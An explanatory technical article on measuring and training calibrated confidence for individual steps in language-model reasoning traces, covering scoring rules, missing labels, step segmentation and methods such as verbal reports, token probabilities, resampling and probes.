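# Calibrated confidence in a language model's own reasoning steps

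## Calibration, scoring rules and the missing labels

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Much of a trace consists of step claims, which are statements that can be true or false, such as a subtotal, a lemma, a remembered fact or a guess about why a program crashed. A step confidence is a probability between 0 and 1 attached to one such claim. Step confidences are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims given 0.7 are true. Checking whether these numbers can be trusted is harder than asking a model for them, because most step claims have no record of whether they are true.

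Confidence scores for individual steps can help locate an error in a model's reasoning. In one school problem, James has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the question asks for the percentage chance that a random card is a water card. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, print a trace whose first two steps correctly give 90 cards at first and 32 water cards after the loss. The trace then calculates the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, without subtracting the 8 lost cards, and ends at 31 instead of 33. An automatic risk score stayed below 0.01 on the two correct steps and rose to 0.473 on the wrong total. Cutting the trace there and restarting from the correct steps gave 33. A single confidence score for the final answer could at best have flagged the 31 as doubtful, without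 showing which step was wrong.

Grading by final answer also passes solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. That may not matter in an exam, but it does when something else uses the individual steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives debugging, teaching and agents that operate tools as cases where one wrong step can do damage even though the answer is right.

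Step confidence can help locate errors, and it can also help a model decide when to stop or ask for help. A model that assigns 0.4 to "this folder is only a backup" should not go on to delete the folder. A model can also use its confidence to decide whether to try again or pass a question to a stronger model. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested both of these uses for confidence in whole answers. Step confidence could also help people supervise work that is too long to read. A reviewer who has time to check only thirty of a thousand claims would like to check the thirty most likely to be wrong, which only works if the confidences rank the claims in roughly the right order.

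### Calibration and discrimination

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct with probability p. If such a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, we expect 80 to be correct.

Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well the confidences distinguish true claims from false ones, regardless of their absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random true claim has a higher confidence than a random false one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

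Ten forecasts are enough to pull the two apart. Take ten step claims, six true and four false, and three imaginary models.

- Model A puts 0.6 on all ten. Six in ten are true, so its calibration is perfect, and it is no help at all in finding the four errors.
- Model B puts 0.9 on each true claim and 0.8 on each false one. Anyone who knew to draw a line at 0.85 would catch every error. Yet the claims at 0.8 are never true, so the numbers are badly wrong as probabilities.
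- Model C puts 0.8 on five claims, of which four are true, and 0.4 on the other five, of which two are true. It is calibrated and also separates the claims to some degree.

B is easier to fix than A. Relabelling 0.9 as 1 and 0.8 as 0 would make B perfect, but no relabelling can fix A, because it gives every claim the same number. In practice, people use less drastic adjustments. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which uses a single fitted number to sharpen or flatten all of a network's probabilities, was often the most effective. Fitting such an adjustment requires a set of claims whose truth is already known.

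Current models need this kind of repair, at least for their answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models, including GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. When the models guessed a person's age at death to within one year, their confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. On easy tests they were underconfident. The five reasoning models did much better than the six ordinary chat models on the lifespan task. All these figures are for final answers, which the researchers could check against an answer key or a life table.

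### Three ways to score a set of confidences

Write q for the stated confidence and y for the outcome, 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. One sorts the forecasts into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts:

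ECE = Σ (forecasts in bin ÷ all forecasts) × |share true in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the squared difference (q − y)², averaged over claims. The logarithmic score is −log q if the claim is true and −log(1 − q) if it is false. Lower is better for all three. The three imaginary models come out as follows, with ten equal bins for ECE and natural logarithms:

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
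|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.6 on everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| B: 0.9 on true, 0.8 on false | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.262 | 0.707 |
| C: 0.8 and 0.4, calibrated | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 | 0.587 |

ECE does not distinguish A from C. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) note in *Just Ask for Calibration* that, in the extreme case, a system that guesses at random between two options and reports 50% confidence every time gets a perfect ECE. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With four bins instead of ten, all of B's forecasts fall in the top bin and its ECE drops from 0.38 to 0.26.

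The Brier score reflects both properties. Grouping the claims by stated confidence splits the score exactly into two parts. The first is miscalibration, the average squared gap between confidence and observed frequency. The second is the uncertainty left inside the groups, the average of f(1 − f), where f is the observed frequency in each group. It shrinks as the groups become purer. A's 0.240 is all leftover uncertainty and B's 0.262 is all miscalibration, so two nearly equal Brier scores can come from opposite faults. It is safer to report ECE and AUROC alongside the Brier score.

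The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. If a model assigns probability 0.99 to a false claim, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. If it assigns probability 1, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that the choice of proper scoring rule can change how two imperfect forecasters rank, even with unlimited data.

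### Why the Brier score is proper

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried about forecasters who announced something other than what they believed to get a better score, and he wanted a rule that gave them no reason to. The ten real forecasts in his worked example, from a period in which it rained three times, score 0.095 in today's form of the rule (Brier's own formula counts rain and no rain separately, which doubles the score). A constant forecast of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated for those ten occasions but scores 0.21, which is worse because, unlike the real forecasts, it doesn't distinguish wet occasions from dry ones.

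A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let the claim be true with probability p and let the report be q. The loss is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so:

Expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

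= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and the square is zero only at q = p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21 if they report 0.7, 0.25 if they report 0.5, and 0.30 if they report 1.

Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Under the plain distance |q − y|, the same forecaster expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. ECE is not proper either, because a forecaster who knows more can still get a perfect result by reporting the overall average on every claim. The logarithmic score is strictly proper because the derivative of its expected loss, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p.

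### The outcome that nobody has

The forecaster in this proof does not need to know whether the claim is true, but whoever computes the score does. The expected loss is an average over y, while an actual score requires an actual y. Outcomes are also needed to compute ECE, which uses the share of true claims in each bin, and AUROC, which depends on which claims are true. Without them, one can still draw a histogram of a model's confidences, but there is nothing to compare it with. Li and colleagues can fairly say that their training method needs no ground-truth confidence scores, meaning that nobody has to supply the ideal value of q, but the method still requires a y for every answer.

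The proof holds for any y recorded as zeros and ones, whether or not y records the truth. Expected loss is lowest when the stated confidence equals the probability of whatever y tracks. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Zhao (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 300 school arithmetic problems. With no labels for individual steps, Zhao compared a confidence computed at each step with whether the final answer was right. ECE rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Zhao warns against concluding that the model became worse at judging its own steps, since the curve describes eventual success and not the truth of any step. The rise may also reflect a change in which problems are counted, because only longer traces have an eighth step and they probably belong to harder problems. At the first step, every confidence lay between 0.802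 and 0.818 while 63% of the answers were right, which accounts for nearly all of the initial 0.186.

Early work on confidence in language models mostly avoided the problem of missing labels because it dealt with answers rather than reasoning steps. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow each arithmetic answer with a confidence such as "61%" or "medium". A program had generated the questions and could mark the answers. This was the first demonstration of calibrated verbalized confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed models their own proposed answers and measured the probability they gave to the option "True". The largest model was reasonably calibrated when given a few examples first. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that chat models such as ChatGPT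 and GPT-4 often stated confidences that were better calibrated than those estimated by repeatedly sampling their answers, in many cases with half the ECE. Also in 2023, Lightman and colleagues studied individual steps. They saw no simple way to automate the marking, so they hired people to label each step positive, negative or neutral up to the first mistake. They used the resulting 800,000 labels, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems, to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a trace.

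### Three kinds of missing label

A label can be missing for quite different reasons, and how much one can still do about it depends on the reason.

Often a claim can be checked, but checking takes too much work. One example is the steps in Lightman and colleagues' dataset, which has nearly 70 labels per problem. *ScalePRM* (2025) calls the reliance on human annotators or known answers the main bottleneck in training models to judge steps. This is the least serious case for testing calibration, however, because a random sample of labels is enough. Labelling a hundred randomly chosen claims with a stated confidence of 0.8 is enough to estimate how often such claims are true to within about 4 percentage points (one standard error), so ten confidence bins need about a thousand labels.

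Only experts can check other claims, such as that two drugs interact, that a court decision still stands, or that a lemma in a specialised field applies. Sampling still works in principle, but having 25 labels instead of 100 doubles the error to 8 points, and experts may disagree. Less qualified people or another model could label the claims instead, but their mistakes will not be random. A judge who cannot check the substance is likely to accept errors that sound right, which are the errors that step confidence ought to catch.

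Some claims cannot be checked yet. Lin and colleagues give economic forecasts and open problems in science and mathematics as examples. A forecast gets its label on a known date, and a conjecture gets one when somebody proves or refutes it. A claim about what would have happened under a different policy may never get one. For all these claims, not even a small sample of labels is available when the score is due. One can measure calibration on checkable claims and assume that it carries over, but Kadavath and colleagues give a reason for caution. They trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, using only trivia questions, and its predictions on trivia were well calibrated. On a story-completion test, the same predictor had a Brier score of 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 0.5. The alternative is to look for evidence in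 the reports themselves, for instance through peer prediction, which scores each report by how well it predicts other agents' reports.

A single trace can contain all three. In a forecast of next year's inflation, anyone can check the arithmetic and an economist can check the reading of the wage data, but nobody can check the forecast for a year. An ECE measured on the arithmetic doesn't show how far to trust the forecast.

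## Deciding what each confidence is about

To test a confidence of 0.7 in a reasoning step, we need to know which words the confidence covers and what would make it right. A reasoning trace doesn't define either, because it is running text that mixes sums, guesses, plans and second thoughts. Anyone who wants confidences for its steps therefore has to choose where each step ends and which property of the step the number describes.

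### Cutting a trace into claims

The usual method is to split the reasoning into steps wherever the model leaves a blank line. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Jury* that a blank line can fall in the middle of a piece of code, a derivation or a list of cases, and that some models rarely use blank lines. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, give an example in which a small model wrote "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", left a blank line and then gave the equation. Splitting there produces one step that cannot be true or false and another that makes little sense alone. With open models that reason at length, the same rule gives more than 150 steps per trace, each about 30 tokens (word pieces) long. Wang and colleagues split only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence, which keeps more code and algebra in one piece.

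A program can also split the reasoning at every sentence, but *TRACES* (2026) notes that one step of a mathematical argument often takes several sentences. If the model numbers its steps, it decides where each one begins. Zhao split at labels such as "Step 3:", or at sentences or lines when the model had written no labels. Labeled steps may range in size from a single subtraction to half a proof. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, attribute this variation to the format of the examples used to tune the model.

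A second language model can divide a trace into steps by meaning, but Wang and colleagues warn that it may divide the same trace differently each time and may change the wording. To guard against changed wording, Xiong and colleagues asked a large model for eight segmentations of each solution and kept only those that reproduced the original exactly. They then trained two smaller models on these segmentations to mark their own steps as they wrote. For the smaller of the two, the average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0, while accuracy on a standard maths test barely changed (44.2% before, 44.7% after). Fewer steps also take less computation to label. Xiong and colleagues sampled 16 continuations from every step, which took about 14 days on eight A100 processors even with the longer steps.

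For factual questions, the model can write its evidence in a fixed form. Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, used triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Tokyo Tower, height, 333m). Each triplet can be matched to one entry in a reference list, which is hard to do with free text, and this let them identify correct answers that rested on wrong evidence. But triplets can't express "if", "unless" or "therefore", so they suit questions that need two or three facts, like those in the paper, better than proofs.

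The size of the pieces also affects measured calibration. Suppose a trace contains 100 claims, five of them false, so 95% of the claims are true. If the claims are grouped into 20 steps of five, with each false claim in a different step, only 75% of the steps are free of error. A constant confidence of 0.95 is then perfectly calibrated for claims but 20 points too high for steps. ECE figures are therefore hard to compare when researchers divide their traces differently. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lets the right size depend on the subject, from a single statement up to a whole theorem.

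Some parts of a reasoning trace are not claims, however the trace is divided. For example, "Let me try induction" is neither true nor false, though it may be a good or bad idea.

### Four things the number could mean

Once the steps are fixed, a confidence can refer to at least four different events:

- The claim is true.
- The claim follows from the steps before it, whether or not those steps are true.
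- The model reaches the correct final answer if it continues from this prefix (the question together with the trace so far). The chance of this is the prefix success probability.
- The text sounds as sure as the model is inside.

Research often fails to distinguish the first two. Lee and Hockenmaier found that "validity" usually means correct calculation in work on mathematics, but in work on factual questions it means that a step follows from earlier ones. You et al. do make the distinction. If we know only that Sarah put on her running shoes and stretched by the pavement, it doesn't follow that she lives in Philadelphia, but she may well live there. They also treat whether a step follows as a matter of degree. The same evidence makes it likely, but not certain, that Sarah is about to go for a run.

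Prefix success is the probability that a particular model will reach the right answer from the steps so far. To estimate it, one samples continuations from that model and takes the share that end in the right answer. A weak model may have a success probability of 0.1 after a flawless start to a hard problem, while a strong one may have 0.9 after a slip. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also distinguish future success from the correctness of the current step, which they argue is already settled.

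The fourth event is a match between a model's wording and its internal confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, score a step as 1 − |D − C|, where D is how decisive the wording sounds and C is an estimate of the model's internal confidence, both between 0 and 1. The score does not depend on whether the step is correct, so a false claim stated decisively scores 1 if the model's internal confidence is equally high.

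### A three-step sum

The first three events can come apart even in simple arithmetic. Take the question 12 × 15 − 30 + 5, whose answer is 155, and a model that makes two mistakes on the way:

| Step | Is it true? | Does it follow? | Did this run end in the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 15 = 190 | No, it is 180 | No | Yes |
| 2. Minus 30 is 160 | No, it is 150 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Adding 5 gives 155 | Yes | No, 160 + 5 = 165 | Yes |

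The three columns never match. For step 2, a perfectly informed forecaster would report 0 for truth and 1 for following. For prefix success, the right number might be 0.2, because a model that carries the 160 forward correctly finishes at 165. It can reach the right answer only by correcting the error or making another error that happens to offset it. The 0.2 can still be right even though this run succeeded, just as a 20% forecast of rain can be right on a day when it rains.

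The table treats every step as a statement about the original expression, but someone could also read step 2 as "190 − 30 = 160", which is true, and step 3 as "160 + 5 = 155", which is false. It helps to write out the full claim before asking for the probability that a step is true.

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call a step like step 2 an accumulation error, meaning that it is valid in itself but rests on a false premise. Steps 1 and 3 contain native errors, which are mistakes made in the step itself. To tell the two kinds of error apart, Mukherjee and colleagues link each step to the earlier steps it depends on and check it against only those steps.

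Many datasets avoid the difficulty by not labelling any steps after the first mistake. *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of maths solutions, labels only the earliest error, on the grounds that the correctness of later steps becomes debatable. In the example, such a label would mark the 190 and leave steps 2 and 3 blank. Copying the verdict on the final answer back to every step would instead mark all three as correct. Solutions to real problems can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier cite figures from *ProcessBench* showing that 51.8% of the solutions with a correct answer to the olympiad-level problems contained a reasoning error.

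### From single steps to a whole chain

Suppose a trace has ten steps, each with a probability of 0.95 of being true given that all the earlier ones are true. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that the whole trace is free of error (the bar means "given"):

P(all true) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × … × P(10 | 1 to 9) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Small errors in the step confidences compound quickly. With 0.97 per step the result is 0.74, and with 0.93 it is 0.48. A trace that the blank-line rule cuts into 150 steps would need about 0.997 per step to reach the same 0.60.

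The rule works only with conditional probabilities. A step's unconditional probability already includes any doubt about the steps it rests on, so multiplying unconditional probabilities counts that doubt repeatedly. For example, ten steps might all be true if a remembered formula is right and all false if it is wrong. If the formula has a 0.95 probability of being right, each step and the whole chain also have a probability of 0.95, but the product is 0.60. Ten unconditional confidences of 0.95 are compatible with any probability for the whole chain from 0.5, if no two errors ever occur together, to 0.95, if all the errors always occur together.

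To choose the best of eight solutions, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores within each one, following Lightman and colleagues. Multiplying makes sense for scores learned from labels that stop at the first mistake, because each score then describes a step that follows only correct steps. But they also multiplied the scores of a model trained to predict success rates, and that product isn't the probability of anything. If the chance of reaching the right answer is 0.8 after each of the first three steps, the product is about 0.51, even though the chance is still 0.8. The product may still put the solutions in a useful order.

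ARES, a method by You and colleagues, averages over the possible premises instead. It starts from the given facts and keeps each one with a probability equal to its chance of being sound. A language model then estimates how strongly the kept premises support the next claim, and ARES adds the claim to them with that probability. A claim's score is its average support over many random runs. In the sum above, ARES would usually drop the 190, leaving nothing to support the 160, so step 2 would get a low score even though it follows from step 1. Step 3 might get a high score, since the question alone implies 155.

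For a chain of ten claims, about 300 runs are enough to bring every score within 0.1 of its exact value with 95% certainty. This guarantee covers only sampling error, so if the model that judges support is wrong, the scores converge on the wrong value. On long artificial chains, ARES found errors with an F1 score of 90.3%, 27.6 points above the next best method. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were right. ARES's lead was less clear on more ordinary material. On PRMBench, a set of maths traces with errors, asking GPT-4o-mini to judge the whole trace at once did as well as ARES with the same model (0.643 against 0.640).

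### Errors that the model repairs

A chance of 0.60 that every step is true does not mean a chance of 0.60 that the answer is right. The model may notice a mistake and go back, or the false step may not matter to the result. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, model this with two probabilities per step. The break probability is the chance that a step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and the repair probability is the chance that it removes an error left by earlier steps. If v is the chance that the reasoning is sound before the step, then afterwards it is:

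new v = v × (1 − break) + (1 − v) × repair

Suppose v starts at 1 and the break probability is 0.05 at each of ten steps. With no repair, the formula reduces to the plain product and gives 0.60. A repair probability of 0.1 raises the result to 0.73, and 0.3 raises it to 0.86.

Repair is hard to learn from human labels that end at the first mistake, because those labels include no examples of repair. Gan and colleagues therefore added solutions for which they knew only whether the final answer was correct. Labels based only on the final answer would count the lucky slip in the three-step sum as a repair, so the researchers used a dataset from which a language model had filtered out doubtful cases. When they used the scores to guide a search through partial solutions, the results were on average 5.6% better than with the process reward model of Zhang and colleagues. This shows that the scores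 are useful for ranking, but it doesn't test whether they are accurate as probabilities.

How often models recover depends heavily on where the error came from. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of several open models. On school arithmetic, the DeepSeek-R1 models they tested gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the reasoning before it still contained the error and its consequences. The models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. They also recovered on newly written problems, so they were not just remembering published answers.

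The pattern nearly vanished without planted errors, with at most 1.9% of traces reaching a wrong conclusion in the reasoning and then giving a right answer. One likely reason is that the model easily detects planted errors, which it would not have written itself, but misses its own. If so, a success probability measured after planted errors would be far too high for natural ones.

### Different targets before and after reasoning

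*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien et al., 2026) tested whether it matters which event a confidence is trained on, using whole answers that could be checked against an answer key. Its models state one confidence before they start to reason and another after they have answered. The first confidence is based only on the question, so its target is the model's success rate on that question, measured over 32 attempts during training. The second is about a particular answer, so its target is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward for each confidence is 1 minus its squared distance from the target, an inverted Brier score. The model is also rewarded for correct answers, so that it can't earn the maximum reward by answering wrongly and reporting a confidence of 0.

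One of their examples shows why the two numbers should be allowed to differ. A flu problem asks how many people each patient infects per round if 196 people are infected after two rounds. The model began with a confidence of 0.8, but it set up the wrong equation and got about 13.5. Since the answer had to be a whole number, it guessed 14, when the correct answer is 13. It then reported a confidence of 0.3.

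Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,000 maths problems. On new problems of the same kind, the smaller model's final confidence had an ECE of 0.028 with CALIBER, against 0.059 with the best method that asks for confidence only once. For the larger model, the ECEs were nearly equal (0.022 and 0.023), but CALIBER had an AUROC of 0.797, while the other method's was 0.508, meaning its confidences barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

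They then swapped the targets, training the early confidence on the single answer and the late one on the success rate. The table gives the ECE of the late confidence:

| Test questions | 7B, matched | 7B, swapped | 30B, matched | 30B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
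| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

Matched targets did better in seven of the eight comparisons, and the advantage was clear on unfamiliar questions. The exception may arise because a late confidence that only repeats the success rate can have a low ECE even if it is no higher for good attempts than for bad ones. Consistent with this, the swapped 7B model had a slightly lower AUROC on the maths problems (0.790 against 0.806).

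In theory, the choice of target should make little difference to the early confidence. The success rate is the average of the single outcomes, so under a squared-error reward the best report is the same for both targets, though the rate is less noisy. Swapping the targets should therefore harm the late confidence, which is the one in the table. The test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the swap, because the smaller CALIBER model trained only its early confidence for the first 400 of 500 steps, while the swapped version spent those steps on the late one.

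Finlay and colleagues report ECE only for the late confidence, but their averages allow a rough check of the early confidence against accuracy. On the maths problems, the 7B model's early confidence averaged about 0.75 and its accuracy was 0.78. The 30B model's early confidence averaged 0.93 and its accuracy was 0.82. On SimpleQA, the 30B model answered only 5% of the questions correctly, but its early confidence averaged 0.88, falling to about 0.45 after reasoning.

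## Getting the number out of the model

There are four main ways to attach a confidence to a reasoning step. One can ask the model for it, compute it from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, or have the model write the step again several times and count how often it agrees with itself. One can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The four routes need different access and cost different amounts:

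| Route | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number or phrase | Text output | A few words per step |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token the model wrote | Almost none |
| Resampling | Text output, and a way to continue from a chosen prefix | About ten continuations per step |
| Probing | Internal activations | Labelled steps for training, then almost none |

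We can ask the model to state how likely a step is to be correct, or train a probe to predict this. Token probabilities and resampling measure how predictable the step was for the model, and only a test against labelled steps can show how closely predictability correlates with correctness.

### Asking for a number or a phrase

A typical request gives the model a scale and says what the ends mean. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked for an integer between two bounds, where the lower meant no confidence and the upper absolute certainty. The conversion to a probability is:

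confidence = (stated number − lower bound) ÷ (upper bound − lower bound)

On a scale from 0 to 20, a 15 becomes 0.75.

Ishii and colleagues got confidences for steps by asking the model for evidence triplets, a number for each triplet and the final answer in a single response. One of their questions is whether a film by Quentin Tarantino or one by Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award first. The model gave 1980 as the year of Kurosawa's first award, with a confidence of 0.3, but the reference list gives 1951. Its final answer, Kurosawa, was still correct. Splitting the request into several calls gave worse results in preliminary tests, so it seems to help to have the evidence and the answer in the same response.

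The model can also choose a phrase such as "likely" or "almost certain" from a fixed list, and a table then converts the phrase into a number. Kadavath and colleagues' method instead reads the probability a model gives to the word "true". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this method on single steps in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*. At best it did little better than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53 across three open models and three datasets.

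### The model's favourite numbers

Models use few of the numbers on a confidence scale. Dai and Wang tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on knowledge questions, school maths and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

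The scale on which a model reports its confidence affects the quality of the reports. Dai and Wang scored each scale by the share of the available information about right and wrong answers that the reported confidences retained, where 1 means that none was lost. A scale from 0 to 20 did modestly better than 0 to 100 for every model (0.95 against 0.92 for GPT-5.2, and 0.89 against 0.82 for Llama 4 Maverick). A scale from 60 to 100 did much worse, at 0.69 for GPT-5.2, because the models gave numbers near the top instead of using the whole range. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the reports were still multiples of five. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, one small model gave numbers well outside it in 21% of its responses. These patterns suggest that the reported number depends partly on which numbers are common in text.

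Training with a calibration reward does not easily teach a model to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per maths question from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and wrong answers also got high numbers. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty equal to the Brier score. ECE fell during training because the model shifted the numbers it used most towards its average accuracy, but AUROC did not improve, so the model had not learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

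The explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually tries. For a given context, the learning signal for each possible number is:

signal = chance of stating the number × (its expected reward − the average reward)

If the model outputs 0.4 once in a thousand answers, the first factor is 0.001, so even a large advantage for 0.4 produces almost no change.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model to imitate examples that use the whole range of confidence values. The researchers sample 50 answers per question and give each answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own correctness (1 or 0). If 40 of the 50 answers are right, right answers get 0.9 and wrong ones 0.4, so the average target is still 0.8. Each target value appears equally often in the training data. The model learns confidence from all the answers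 but imitates the reasoning of only the correct ones. Adding this stage before the same reinforcement learning lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects.

After this preparation, the best scale depended on the subject. On maths, increments of 0.01 gave a lower ECE than increments of 0.05, integers from 0 to 9, or the words low, medium and high. On other subjects the integers did best, with an ECE of 0.167 against 0.182 for increments of 0.01. Both this paper and Dai and Wang's tested confidence in final answers, so the best scale for reasoning steps is still an open question.

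### Reading the token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The simplest step confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the n tokens in the step:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 have a geometric mean of 0.74. Their product is only 0.41, and it would keep shrinking as the step got longer, even if the model gave every token a high probability.

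This number depends on the wording as much as on the claim. A model may split its probability between two ways of stating a fact it is confident about, and it may give a high probability to the wording of a popular misconception. Liu and colleagues tested the average log-probability of a step, which ranks steps in the same order as the geometric mean. Its AUROC was below 0.5 in eight of their nine tests, meaning that false steps tended to score higher than true ones. The lowest AUROC was 0.25.

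One alternative, called DeepConf, looks at how sharply the model prefers its leading candidate at each position. Gani and colleagues take the five most probable tokens, average their negative log-probabilities, average again over the step, divide by 8 and cap the result at 1:

score at one position = −(log p₁ + … + log p₅) ÷ 5

A higher score means more confidence because the four runners-up dominate the sum, and their terms grow as their probabilities fall. If the leading token has probability 0.96 and the others 0.01 each, the score divided by 8 is 0.46. If the others have 0.0001 each, it is 0.92. The 8 comes from the range of scores in preliminary experiments, so the result lies between 0 and 1, but it is not the probability of any event. Converting it to a probability requires a fit to labelled steps.

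Another method carries doubt forward from earlier steps. Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, compare the model's internal representations of neighbouring steps and ignore tokens with only weak links to the step before. They average the token probabilities that remain, which gives a local confidence q for the step, and combine it with the running confidence p:

new p = δ × q + (1 − δ) × old p

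Here δ is a weight between 0 and 1. For Qwen3-8B's final answers on Chinese university entrance maths, this smoothing gave an ECE of 0.036, against 0.140 for average token probabilities. It is less suitable for finding a particular error because, with δ at 0.4, a step whose own confidence is 0.3 still gets 0.66 if the running confidence was 0.9.

### Resampling the step from its prefix

To resample a step, one lets the model continue several times from the prefix before it and counts how many continuations agree with the original:

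confidence = continuations that agree ÷ all continuations

For each step they test, Gani and colleagues sample ten continuations of up to 200 tokens, and a language model judges whether each is consistent with the original. To limit computation, they test at most 20 steps per trace, always including the first and last. This still requires up to 40,000 extra tokens and 200 judgements per trace. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of the agreement rate, with a standard error of 0.16 if the true rate is 0.5.

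The meaning of agreement depends heavily on the prefix. In the sum 12 × 15 − 30 + 5, suppose the model has written that 12 × 15 is 190 and that subtracting 30 leaves 160. If it restarts after the 190, it will probably write 160 nearly every time, so the false 160 gets a confidence close to 1. If it restarts from the question, it may often write 180, so the 190 gets a low confidence. Resampling from the prefix can therefore show where the reasoning first went wrong, but it tends to give high confidence to errors that the model carries forward.

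Ishii and colleagues instead sample ten complete responses to the question and score each triplet by the share of responses that contain it. This avoids conditioning on an earlier mistake, but a correct triplet gets a low score if most responses reason through different steps or word it differently.

Neither version can detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 false triplets that appeared in all ten responses. In 49%, the model got a number or date slightly wrong, such as 1873 for 1871; in 38%, it confused similar names or things; and in 10%, it copied a detail from the question into the evidence. Training a model to increase agreement may teach it to repeat such mistakes even more consistently.

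### Probing the activations

A probe needs a set of steps labelled true or false. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2026) built a dataset in which the same question and earlier steps lead to either a true or a false next step. In one example about whether coral is an animal, the true next step is that coral polyps catch plankton with their tentacles, and the false one is that they photosynthesize using algae.

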